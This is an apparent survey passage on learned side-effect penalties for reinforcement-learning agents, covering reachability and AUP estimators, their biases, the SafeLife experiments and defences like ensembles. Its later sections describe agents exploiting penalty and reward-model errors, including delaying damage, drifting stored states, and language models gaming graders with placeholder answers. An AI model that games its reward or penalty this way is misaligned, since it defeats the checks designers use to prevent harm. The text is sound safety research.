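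*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) still describes successor features and FB as the most successful methods for handling new rewards without further training. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an FB model in simulation and ran it on a real humanoid robot, which could take up a requested pose or follow a recorded movement without retraining. The robot's full state is described by 463 numbers covering its height, pose, rotation and velocities. They include no other objects, so a penalty based on this embedding could not detect a broken vase.

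### The rank limit

If F and B each produce d numbers, the model can represent only d independent patterns of future visits. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact FB model needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The robot in a room with 160,000 states and three actions would need a d of at least 480,000, and in a continuous room no finite d is enough. Touati and colleagues used 50 or 100. When d is too small, the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large for some rewards, however big the networks are.

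In the earlier example with ten vases, a UVFA needed only eleven numbers per state because of its sigmoid. FB uses a plain dot product. Without discounting, the reachability table for these vases has rank 1,024, so FB needs 1,024 numbers per state to represent it exactly.

A smaller model may still be accurate on average. Touati and Ollivier expected FB to keep long-range patterns and blur local detail. In a grid maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, while the values for d = 75 were visibly sharper. For a penalty, blurring would probably hide a small nudge before it hid a blocked corridor. A vase that stays broken for the rest of the episode is a long-lasting difference, so the model might keep it, depending on the training data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes an FB model's quality to both d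 and the coverage of the data.

Touati and Ollivier also note that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0, so losing access to a goal defined by such a reward adds nothing to the penalty.

Zheng and colleagues also found that FB can fail to converge, because F and B depend on the policies and the policies depend on F. Their one-step version learns the future visits of the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. In small test problems its errors were 100,000 times smaller, and across ten larger domains its average performance without further training was 24% better. Using it for a penalty would involve a trade-off, because the more reliable model no longer estimates what the best policy could reach.

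### Merged states

An encoder that ignores the vase causes a more complete failure. Suppose it maps two states to the same point when they differ only in whether the vase is broken:

φ(robot here, vase whole) = φ(robot here, vase broken)

Every estimate computed from φ is then the same for both states. If the robot is in the same place in the baseline state and the current state, R̂(b; y) = R̂(s; y) for every reference state y, and the penalty for breaking the vase is exactly 0. Adding reference states, using a quasimetric, or increasing β does not change this. The designer may find this error harder to notice than the one caused by a symmetric distance, where breaking the vase changes the penalty by the wrong amount.

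In a model with separate networks for states and goals, either network alone can cause this error. If the state network F leaves out the vase, every goal has the same value from the current state as from the baseline state. If the goal network B leaves it out, the goals "robot at the window, vase whole" and "robot at the window, vase broken" become a single goal, which the robot can reach whether or not the vase is broken.

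Designers sometimes deliberately give B only part of the state. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave F the full screen images and B only the player's position, which makes learning easier and is enough for any reward that depends only on position. In the robot's room, a penalty built this way could detect fallen shelves that block the storeroom, because the robot can no longer reach the positions inside, but it would miss a broken vase that leaves every position reachable.

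Merging states is useful when it removes details such as the arrangement of air molecules, but a designer can't tell from the training objective alone whether the encoder has discarded information about the air, the vase or both. Comparing the embeddings of a whole and a broken vase would show whether the encoder distinguishes them, but this check only covers objects that the designer thinks to test.

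### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

The closest large-scale test of a side-effect penalty with a learned embedding used attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the game SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then adapted AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

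SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. Its task reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how far the final positions of the green cells are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score. The environment has billions of states, and small disturbances can spread.

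AUP preserves the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards rather than its ability to reach states. With one auxiliary reward, the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

where Q is the best total of the auxiliary reward that the agent can obtain after an action, and λ here is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary reward in this experiment came from an autoencoder that compressed each image of the game into a single number. That number was the reward. Training took five million steps in most tasks:

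1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and collected images, which Turner and colleagues used to train the autoencoder.
2. For the next million steps, a network learned Q for the autoencoder's output.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task with the penalty. Q stayed fixed, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

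| Task | What the agent has to do | Side effects relative to the unpenalised agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Create grey cells in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

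Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used to train them, with eight levels in each training set. The results varied considerably between sets.

Turner and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder mattered by replacing it with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. This worked less well in the three tasks without random events, and in prune-still-easy it did no better than having no penalty. The results for append-spawn are unclear because they first write that the random version did extremely poorly there, then that it matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48%. Their discussion supports the second account. A learned embedding therefore seems to help in some tasks, but an almost arbitrary reward can also prevent side effects.

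A simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its initial state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still. Both did well on side effects in append-still-easy, but the simpler penalty led to less task reward in all three tasks. Nothing changes in these tasks unless the agent intervenes, so counting changed cells nearly measures the side-effect score itself. In append-spawn, where yellow cells appear at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

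In append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues tried autoencoders that encoded the state as 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and used random weighted sums of these numbers as the auxiliary reward. For most training set sizes, larger embeddings led to more side effects, though still fewer than without a penalty. An exception was training on a new level in every episode, where 16 numbers showed promise. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also gave surprisingly poor results, although AUP had needed about five in one small grid world.

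Turner and colleagues suggest that rewards based on larger embeddings are harder to learn, which leaves Q less accurate. Their learning curves are consistent with this. They also suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the agent's ability to earn many different rewards at once, so a single reward can represent the rest. A third hypothesis is that the penalty happens to guide the agent towards its task, which would explain why the penalised agent sometimes learned faster than the unpenalised one. They did not test these explanations separately.

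The single number succeeded even though it cannot distinguish billions of states and so merges many of them. The autoencoder only defined the reward, while the Q-network received the game's full internal state. The Q-network could therefore register damage whenever the damage affected how high the agent could push that number in future. A reachability penalty that compared states by the same number could not register damage this way.

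## Computing the penalty from estimated values

Once the designer has chosen K reference states and trained an estimator R̂, computing the penalty takes only simple arithmetic. After each action, the program does the following:

1. Obtain the baseline state b from a simulator or a learned model.
2. Estimate R̂(b; y_k), the reachability of each reference state y_k from the baseline state.
3. Estimate R̂(s; y_k), the reachability of the same reference states from the current state s.
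4. Subtract the second estimate from the first.
5. Replace negative differences with 0.
6. Average the results over all K reference states.
7. Multiply the average by β and subtract it from the task reward.

Suppose the vase stands ten steps from the robot's starting point, and the robot has just driven there and broken it. Nothing else in the room moves, so in the baseline state the robot is still at the start and the vase is intact. The table uses γ = 0.99, five reference states, and invented estimates.

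| Reference state | True R from b | True R from s | True loss | Estimate from b | Estimate from s | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at window, vase whole | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Robot at far wall, vase whole | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Robot at far wall, vase broken | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Robot at start, vase broken | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
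| Robot at door, vase broken | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.34** | | | **0.324** |

With β = 2, the robot loses 0.65 of its reward, compared with 0.68 under the true values. The two figures are close partly because errors offset each other. False reachability lowers the loss in the first row, while noise in the fourth row turns a gain of 0.08 into a loss of 0.07.

### Errors in the difference

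If the estimates from b and s have errors e_b and e_s, their difference has error e_b − e_s, so an error that affects both equally cancels. For example, if the network overestimates the window's reachability by 0.1 from both states, the estimated loss for the window is still correct. Errors of scale do not cancel, since halving both estimates also halves the loss. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced AUP, divides its penalty by the total auxiliary value available after a no-op. Dividing a reachability penalty by the average of R̂(b; y_k) would similarly remove a common scale error.

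In the worst case, the two errors have opposite signs and add up. So if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the average loss is within 2ε of its true value. The convergence proof in *Conservative Agency* uses this bound, which also holds for reachability.

Random errors usually fall between these extremes. If each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors at b and s have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

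τ = σ · √(2 · (1 − ρ))

With σ = 0.1, τ is 0.14 for independent errors and 0.045 for a correlation of 0.9. A network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs, so more of the error cancels when the robot has moved only slightly. But if the network's output barely depends on the state of the vase, the real loss cancels too.

Distant reference states make small changes hard to measure. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model in which the error in an estimated distance grows in proportion to the distance. The agent stands T steps from a goal and compares the state one step closer with the state one step further away. It ranks them wrongly with probability

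Φ(−√2 / (σ · √(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ is now the relative error. With σ = 0.1, the probability is 8% at ten steps and 44% at 100 steps, which is hardly better than guessing. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) likewise describes the advantage of one action over another as nearly impossible to determine for distant goals.

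For γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, a 10% error in distance changes the estimated reachability by about 0.04. One step towards the goal changes the true value by only 0.004, while permanently blocking the way there changes it by 0.37. At this distance, the penalty can therefore still detect lasting damage but not short delays. Turner and colleagues suggest in their SafeLife paper that a network could be trained to directly predict the difference between acting and doing nothing, but did not test this.

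### A penalty for harmless actions

Suppose an action has changed nothing that matters, so every true loss is 0, and the five estimated differences are 0.09, −0.16, 0.05, −0.09 and 0.11. Their average is 0. Step 5 sets the two negative ones to 0, so the penalty is 0.25/5 = 0.05.

For normally distributed errors with mean 0, the expected penalty when nothing has changed is

E[max(e_b − e_s, 0)] = τ / √(2π)

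which is σ/√π for independent errors. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected penalty is about 0.056. If the penalty used absolute differences, as AUP does, the figure would be twice as large, about 0.113. Real estimates cannot follow a normal distribution exactly, because reachability lies between 0 and 1, but cutting off negative differences raises the average for any noise that is sometimes negative.

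Adding reference states does not reduce this bias. With independent errors, the standard deviation of the penalty falls from 0.037 with five reference states to 0.008 with 100 and 0.0008 with 10,000, but the average stays at 0.056. Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as K grows.

The bias is largest when the true loss is zero. It raises the expected estimate to 0.12 for a true loss of 0.1 and is negligible for a true loss of 0.5. Noise therefore makes harmless actions look more like slightly harmful ones.

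No correction removes the bias in every case. Van Hasselt explains in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) that no estimator of the larger of two normal means is unbiased for all possible means. The loss max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0) equals the larger of the two reachabilities minus R(s; y), so adding an unbiased estimate of R(s; y) to an unbiased estimate of the loss would give an unbiased estimate of the larger mean.

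A designer could still choose the direction of the bias. The split-sample method in van Hasselt's paper would use two independently trained networks, the first to detect whether reachability has fallen and the second to estimate the size of the fall. If nothing has changed, the second network's errors average out to 0. If reachability has really fallen by 0.1, the expected estimate is 0.076, because the first network sometimes fails to detect the fall. The method doubles the number of evaluations, and two networks trained on the same record are unlikely to have fully independent errors.

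With a stepwise baseline and an exact simulator, the state after a no-op is the baseline state itself. The network receives the same input twice, so the errors cancel and the penalty is exactly 0. Every other action incurs an average penalty of 0.056 · β from noise, which biases the agent towards doing nothing. If the baseline runs from the start of the episode, the errors cancel only if the agent has stayed in the baseline state. Once the robot has moved, it incurs the penalty at every step, even while standing still.

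Noise can also lead the robot to cause damage rather than take a long detour. Suppose the baseline is stepwise, there is no discounting, and half of the reference states have a whole vase. Breaking the vase then incurs a one-time penalty of about 0.53 · β, including noise. A detour of at least nine extra steps incurs a larger penalty from noise alone, so the robot drives through the vase however large β is.

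### Predicting the baseline state

In the 2018 experiments, the baseline state came from a perfect model. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues instead sampled it from the outcomes the agent had seen after taking a no-op. Where the agent had not yet tried a no-op, they assumed that it would leave the state unchanged. They report that this gave similar results to using an exact model in their grid worlds.

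The assumption is harmless in a room where nothing moves by itself. In the sushi restaurant, however, the predicted baseline state can still have the dish on the belt when a customer would have eaten it. The agent is then penalized for the loss of the dish, which gives it a reason to take the dish off the belt. The assumption can also make the penalty too low. If a cleaner would have picked up a fallen vase, the predicted baseline state still has the vase on the floor, and the agent is not penalized for getting in the cleaner's way.

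In a continuous room, the robot never returns to exactly the same state, so without generalisation every state counts as untried. A baseline meant to run from the start then never leaves the starting state. When Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in 2018, the agent with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt. A usable method therefore needs a model that predicts no-op outcomes for new states.

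Such a model can drift over many steps because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If one step adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies existing errors by at most L, the error after k steps is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The bound in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) levels off if L is below 1, grows in proportion to k if L is 1, and grows geometrically if L is above 1. With an error of 1 cm per step, the bound after 100 steps is 10 cm for L = 0.9, 1 m for L = 1, and 26 m for L = 1.05, which is larger than the robot's room.

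Measured errors also vary. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a model with low short-term error became unstable, and its error grew exponentially with prediction length. The errors of three other models grew much less. In a task with a spinning object, errors even fell, probably because the object came to rest.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists remedies including making shorter predictions, using disagreement between several models to estimate uncertainty, and regularly correcting predictions against observations. A baseline predicted from the initial state can't be corrected this way, because the robot never observes the room in which it did nothing. A stepwise baseline restarts from the real previous state at every step, so it needs only one prediction each time.

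However, a single step misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls off and breaks, the baseline state also has a broken vase. The 2018 paper therefore adds inaction rollouts, which follow both states forward under no-ops. It replaces R(x; y) in the penalty with

(1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · R(x_k; y)

where x_k is the state k no-ops after x. With γ = 0.99, predictions at least 100 steps ahead receive 37% of the weight, so drift matters again. Both rollouts use the same model, and some of its errors may cancel.

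AUP can avoid predicting the baseline by comparing the learned value of an action with the learned value of a no-op in the same state. A reachability penalty could do the same with Q(s, a; g). But these values assume that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, so the penalty hardly counts a vase on the belt as lost while the robot could still rescue it. In *Conservative Agency*, an agent that used only this one-step comparison failed a test with a delayed effect, while an agent that also used nine-step rollouts passed.

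Random events add another error. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the program samples the baseline state independently of what really happens. Even if the agent does nothing, there is a 9% chance that the vase breaks in reality but not in the baseline, and the agent is then penalized. It could avoid the penalty by stopping the person from coming in. Krakovna and colleagues propose using the same random events in both cases, but they do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

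### Setting β with noisy estimates

With exact values, β only has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of causing damage. Noise in the estimates also puts an upper limit on β, because the penalties for harmless steps add up. Suppose the detour around the vase takes 20 steps and earns a task reward of 1, and the path through it takes 18 steps and earns 1.05. The other assumptions are the same as in the last vase calculation.

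| Standard deviation of each estimate | Expected penalty per harmless step, before β | β needed for the detour | β above which the robot stays still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.169 | No value works | 0.30 |

In the last row, the robot drives through the vase if β is below 0.30 and does nothing if it is higher.

A similar dilemma can arise without estimation errors. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes environments so sensitive that ordinary movements change a great deal. A large penalty weight then stops the agent from acting, while a small one may allow real damage.

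Noise affects Krakovna and colleagues' two rules for choosing β differently. Under their 2018 rule, the designer picks the β with the best hidden performance score. This detects a β that leads to damage, but only if the designer can already score the damage. Under their 2020 rule, the designer picks the highest β that preserves all or most of the task reward. This also works where nobody has listed the side effects, but it can fail without warning. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the designer would select a β just below 0.30, and the robot would earn its full reward by breaking the vase. A designer could check for this failure in a simulator with a few known kinds of damage before relying on the rule elsewhere.

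Like Krakovna on AXRP, *Conservative Agency* suggests starting with a cautious penalty weight and lowering it. In SafeLife, agents became more conservative when the final AUP weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights they stopped moving. Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training, because an agent that faces a large penalty too early may learn to do nothing before it finds a safer way to complete the task. Noise may have contributed to the inaction, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the penalty for real effects.

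### Freezing or updating the estimator

The designer can train the estimator first and then freeze it, which gives the agent a fixed objective. The designer can also keep training the estimator alongside the agent, so that the estimator can learn about states the agent reaches only later.

*Conservative Agency* trains the penalty and the agent's values together and proves that both converge. The proof assumes finitely many states, values stored in a table, and unlimited exploration, so it does not extend to a neural network in a continuous environment.

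A changing reward can disrupt learning even when it is small. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents with an extra reward whose weights a language model revised during training. The extra reward was only about 5% as large as the main one, but the paper attributes the agents' failure to changes in the extra reward. Agents that learn from stored experience also reuse rewards computed with old weights. For a side-effect penalty, the program can store the current and baseline states instead of the penalty, then recompute the penalty whenever it uses the record.

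Evidence on freezing is mixed, and apart from SafeLife it comes from learned rewards rather than side-effect penalties. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents with a reward model frozen after pretraining matched the best achievable comparison in five of seven tasks. In *Cooper* (2025), a language model trained against a frozen reward model saw its score on a mathematics test fall from 58% to below 52% once it began exploiting the reward model's errors. When the reward model was updated during training, the final score was 58%.

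A compromise is to freeze the estimator for long periods and retrain it between them on new experience and a permanent set of damaging transitions. The designer would then have to recheck β after each update, since a change in the noise changes the range of β values that work.

### Computation per step

With a two-network UVFA, the basic penalty takes little computation, but inaction rollouts of k steps add about 2k state-network passes and about 2k model predictions to every step. In a deterministic environment, a baseline that runs from the start takes less computation because it does not depend on the agent's actions. The program can compute the baseline's states and their reachability values once and reuse them in every episode with the same starting state, until the estimator changes.

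The published computing times are modest. Krakovna and colleagues' UVFA agent took 0.2 seconds per episode in the box-and-coin puzzles. In SafeLife, a training run with AUP took eight GPU-hours, compared with six for the same algorithm without a penalty, but AUP used only one auxiliary reward.

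## How an agent can exploit the errors, and how to test for it

An estimator can be accurate on average and still fail as part of a penalty, because the agent favors plans with low estimated penalties. Among plans that do the same harm, the one with the lowest estimate is often the one whose penalty the network has underestimated most.

### Selection of favourable errors

Suppose the robot compares 100 routes that all break the vase. Each has a true penalty of 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Most estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, but the lowest of the 100 is 0.25 on average, about 2.5 standard deviations too low.

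Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect for a system that picks the best-scoring of M candidates. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average error of the selected candidate is at most

s · √(2 · ln M)

The table applies this to the robot's routes.

| Routes compared | True penalty of each | Lowest estimate, on average | Lowest average the limit allows |
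|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Suppose the routes through the vase earn 0.6 more task reward than the detour, the detour has no penalty, and β = 2. The penalty for breaking the vase, after multiplying by β, should be 1, so the detour is better. If the robot compares ten routes through the vase, the lowest estimate of this penalty averages 0.69, and the robot still takes the detour. If it compares 100 routes, the lowest estimate averages 0.50, and the robot breaks the vase.

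Any procedure that ranks plans by task reward minus estimated penalty favours plans whose penalty the network underestimates, and so does a learning algorithm that repeats whatever earned the most reward. The robot can therefore exploit the network's errors without knowing about them or intending any harm.

An error of 0.1 in the whole penalty may seem large, since averaging over many reference states cancels noise. If the estimated loss for each of K reference states has an error with standard deviation τ, and the errors for any two of them have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

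τ · √(1/K + ρ · (K − 1)/K)

With τ = 0.14 and K = 100, this is 0.014 if the errors are independent and 0.10 if their correlation is 0.5. The errors are likely to be strongly correlated, because a network that fails to distinguish a broken vase from a whole one will probably make that error for every goal with a whole vase.

The limit assumes that large errors are very rare. If the network misses the damage completely on one route in 1,000, the chance that the robot has at least one such route available is 1% with ten routes, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay unbiased given everything the search has seen. A learning agent probably violates this condition. If an error gives one route a low penalty, the agent tries similar routes, which are likely to have the same error.

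Some errors give the agent no advantage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same constant for every option, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the robot's penalty were 0.1 too low for every plan, including the detour and doing nothing, the robot would still make the same choices.

The closest measurement of this effect comes from research on agents that must keep a cumulative cost, such as time spent in hazardous areas, below a limit. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared a network's predicted costs with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. With two established algorithms, the predictions were consistently and significantly too low in various environments. They explain that the policy tends to shift towards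 actions with low predicted costs, including those whose predictions are too low, and that later updates then build on these low predictions.

In those tasks, the agent received the true penalty for every step, so experience could eventually correct a prediction. A robot with a learned reachability penalty never receives the true penalty. If it breaks the vase and the network underestimates the resulting loss of reachability, the robot receives only that low estimate.

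### Gaps in the approximation

Favourable errors can come from random noise, but also from systematic gaps left by the approximations behind the penalty. Averaging over more estimates does not shrink these gaps.

**Missing reference states.** Suppose a house contains 1,000 fragile objects, each whole in half of all states, and the designer chooses a fixed set of ten reference states. On average, about one object will be broken in all ten, and smashing that object adds nothing to the penalty. If it stands beside a shortcut, training will tend to lead the robot to take the shortcut even if doing so breaks the object. With 20 reference states, the expected number of such objects falls to about 0.001.

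**Merged states.** If a whole vase and a broken one have the same embedding, breaking the vase has a penalty of 0 on every route. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, found a similar problem in planners that choose actions by their distance to a goal in an embedding. In one test environment, a hard push can permanently tip over a cup. Three standard training methods produced embeddings that mixed tipped cups with upright ones. When the goal was 40 steps away, planners using these embeddings failed in 38% to 52% of trials, mostly through irreversible events. In a grid world with a cliff, they failed in 41% to 76%. With Hu's own embedding, which uses a quasimetric, the failure rate stayed near zero in both environments. These planners had no side-effect penalty, but the results show that optimising over a poor embedding can lead to irreversible harm.

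**False reachability in unfamiliar states.** Suppose the network correctly gives states with a whole vase a reachability of 0 after the vase breaks in the living room, but gives them 0.6 after it breaks in the hallway, because its training data included no broken vases there. If half of the reference states have a whole vase, the undiscounted penalty for breaking it is 0.5 in the living room and 0.2 in the hallway. A robot that needs the vase out of its way may therefore learn to push it into the hallway, where it breaks. *Search on the Replay Buffer* calls such false links "wormholes" and warns that graph search will exploit them.

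The robot can also reduce its penalty by delaying the damage. Suppose it clears its path by putting the vase on a slow conveyor belt, and the vase falls off T steps later. With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the robot receives only γ^T times the penalty for breaking the vase at once, and no further penalty when the vase falls. For T = 100 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.6% of the full penalty. With a baseline that runs from the start, the robot would be penalized when the damage happens, unless the episode has already ended.

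**Changes to the stored states.** If the robot refreshes its store of states from its own experience and breaks the vase early in every episode, the store gradually fills with broken-vase states. At the replacement rate in the UVFA experiment, about 63% of the original entries are gone after 10,000 new states. The penalty for breaking the vase then falls, which makes the robot more likely to break it again. This can happen even if the agent maximises reward within each episode and so has no incentive to manipulate the store for later episodes.

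**Low estimates from the baseline state.** A loss is the difference between two estimates, so the robot also benefits when the estimate from the baseline state is too low. Suppose the lights go out every evening, and from a dark camera image the network gives whole-vase goals a reachability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The lights go out whether or not the robot acts, so this drop adds nothing to the penalty. If the robot waits until dark, breaking the vase adds at most 0.1 per goal. Switching off the lights itself would not help, because the penalty would then include the apparent drop from 0.9 to 0.1.

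The agent can also influence a learned prediction of the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues based their prediction on what had happened when the agent took a no-op. If the robot does nothing only when the vase is already toppling, a model that generalises from these cases may predict that the vase always falls when the robot does nothing. The robot would then receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

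### Evidence from learned rewards

No published experiment appears to show an agent exploiting the errors of a learned reachability penalty. The UVFA agents caused side effects that agents with exact values avoided, which shows that the approximation was unreliable but does not prove exploitation. The network may simply have estimated the shortest route incorrectly in some training runs, and Krakovna and colleagues did not report whether its errors were larger on the routes the agents chose than on other routes.

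Better evidence comes from agents that maximise a learned reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. They kept Robometer fixed and measured the results from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received.

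Each training run lasted 5,040 attempts. The table shows simulation test results from 512 starting situations, averaged over five runs for each reward.

| Outcome | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with the simulator's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Failed and opened the wrong drawer | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

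The second change under the true reward is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, 8.3% of trials ended with the wrong drawer open before training, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward. The success rate improved in every case, so checking it alone would not have revealed any increase in side effects.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. If an attempt has probability p₀ before training and earns reward r, its probability afterwards is proportional to

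p₀ · e^(η · r)

where η measures the strength of the optimisation. When η is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61, slightly less than success at 0.64, but the average attempt scored only 0.32. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved nothing with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

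The same could happen with a side-effect penalty. Suppose that before training, the robot takes the detour in 20% of runs, drives through the vase in 10%, and never arrives in 70%. The task reward is 1 for the detour, 1.05 for driving through the vase, and 0 for not arriving. With β = 2 and the correct penalty of 0.5, a run that breaks the vase scores 0.05, which is below the average of 0.21. If the network estimates the penalty as 0.25, the same run scores 0.55, which is above the average of 0.26. At η = 2, the share of runs that break the vase falls to 5% with the correct penalty but rises to 12% with the estimate. The detour scores highest in both cases, so stronger optimisation would eventually reduce the damage. If the error were large enough for breaking the vase to score higher than the detour, stronger optimisation would increase the damage.

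Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked a reward's errors over a longer training run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. A weaker model graded each answer against a fixed list of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger model graded answers to a separate set of questions. The scores from both graders rose at first, but the stronger grader's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's scores fell about 22 points from their peak.

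A constant bias in either grader could not make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger grader is also a model and may make different errors as the answers change. But they found that late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied general criteria such as being well organised.

An agent that minimises a reachability penalty selects for errors in it, just as an agent that maximises a learned reward does. But a learned reward may give very high scores to useless behaviour, whereas a reachability penalty cannot fall below 0. The most the robot can gain from underestimated harm is therefore to avoid the penalty entirely. It then has the same incentives as an agent with no penalty for that harm. The task also limits which errors matter, since a false estimate for a vase in an empty attic gives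 the robot no advantage unless it has a reason to go there.

### Defences and their costs

**Ensembles.** A designer can train several networks and average their penalties, so that a plan needs favourable errors from most of them. The earlier formula for averages applies, with the number of networks in place of K. The table shows how far, on average, the lowest of 100 estimated penalties falls below the true value if each network's penalty has a standard deviation of 0.1.

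| Correlation between networks | 1 network | 5 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Networks trained on the same data tend to share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models for language models. Ensembles worked better than single models, especially when their members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in the final stage. But some forms of exploitation remained because all the members had similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, training converges to the policy that scores best on their biased average.

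Disagreement between the networks does not reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab show that if all members of an ensemble overstate an answer's quality by the same amount, their scores are identical to those of accurate members scoring a better answer. In the robot's case, five networks whose inputs leave out the vase would all predict that breaking it does no harm. Only outside evidence, such as exact values from a simulator, can expose the error.

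An ensemble can also provide the cautious combination described earlier, which uses the highest estimate from the baseline state and the lowest from the current state. With five networks and independent errors of 0.1, the average penalty for a harmless step is 0.23, compared with 0.056 for a single network. Even standing still incurs this penalty. If the designer exempts standing still, the robot in the earlier example with a 20-step detour does nothing when β is above 0.21, but prefers the detour to the shortcut only when β is above 1.4. No value of β therefore makes it take the detour, whereas any value between 0.14 and 0.89 did with a single network.

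In a version with smaller penalties, each network computes the whole penalty from both states, and the agent receives the highest of the five results. Standing still incurs no penalty, even without a special rule, and a harmless step incurs a penalty of about 0.066 with 100 reference states. This version gives less protection when all the networks lack information about both states. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a related rule for agents with a cost limit, which adds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to its average cost estimate. According to the paper, this makes the agent safer but leaves it fewer policies to choose from.

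If the designer trains the estimator on data from another source and then freezes it, the robot cannot change the stored states or the estimates. The data could come from a scripted program that deliberately breaks objects in a simulator, which would also supply the examples of irreversible damage that a careful robot avoids producing. However, the robot can still exploit the same errors throughout training. Luo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used frozen graders, and their agents still exploited them.

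Retraining can remove errors that the agent has found. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. For a reachability penalty, the new data would have to include failed attempts to undo damage.

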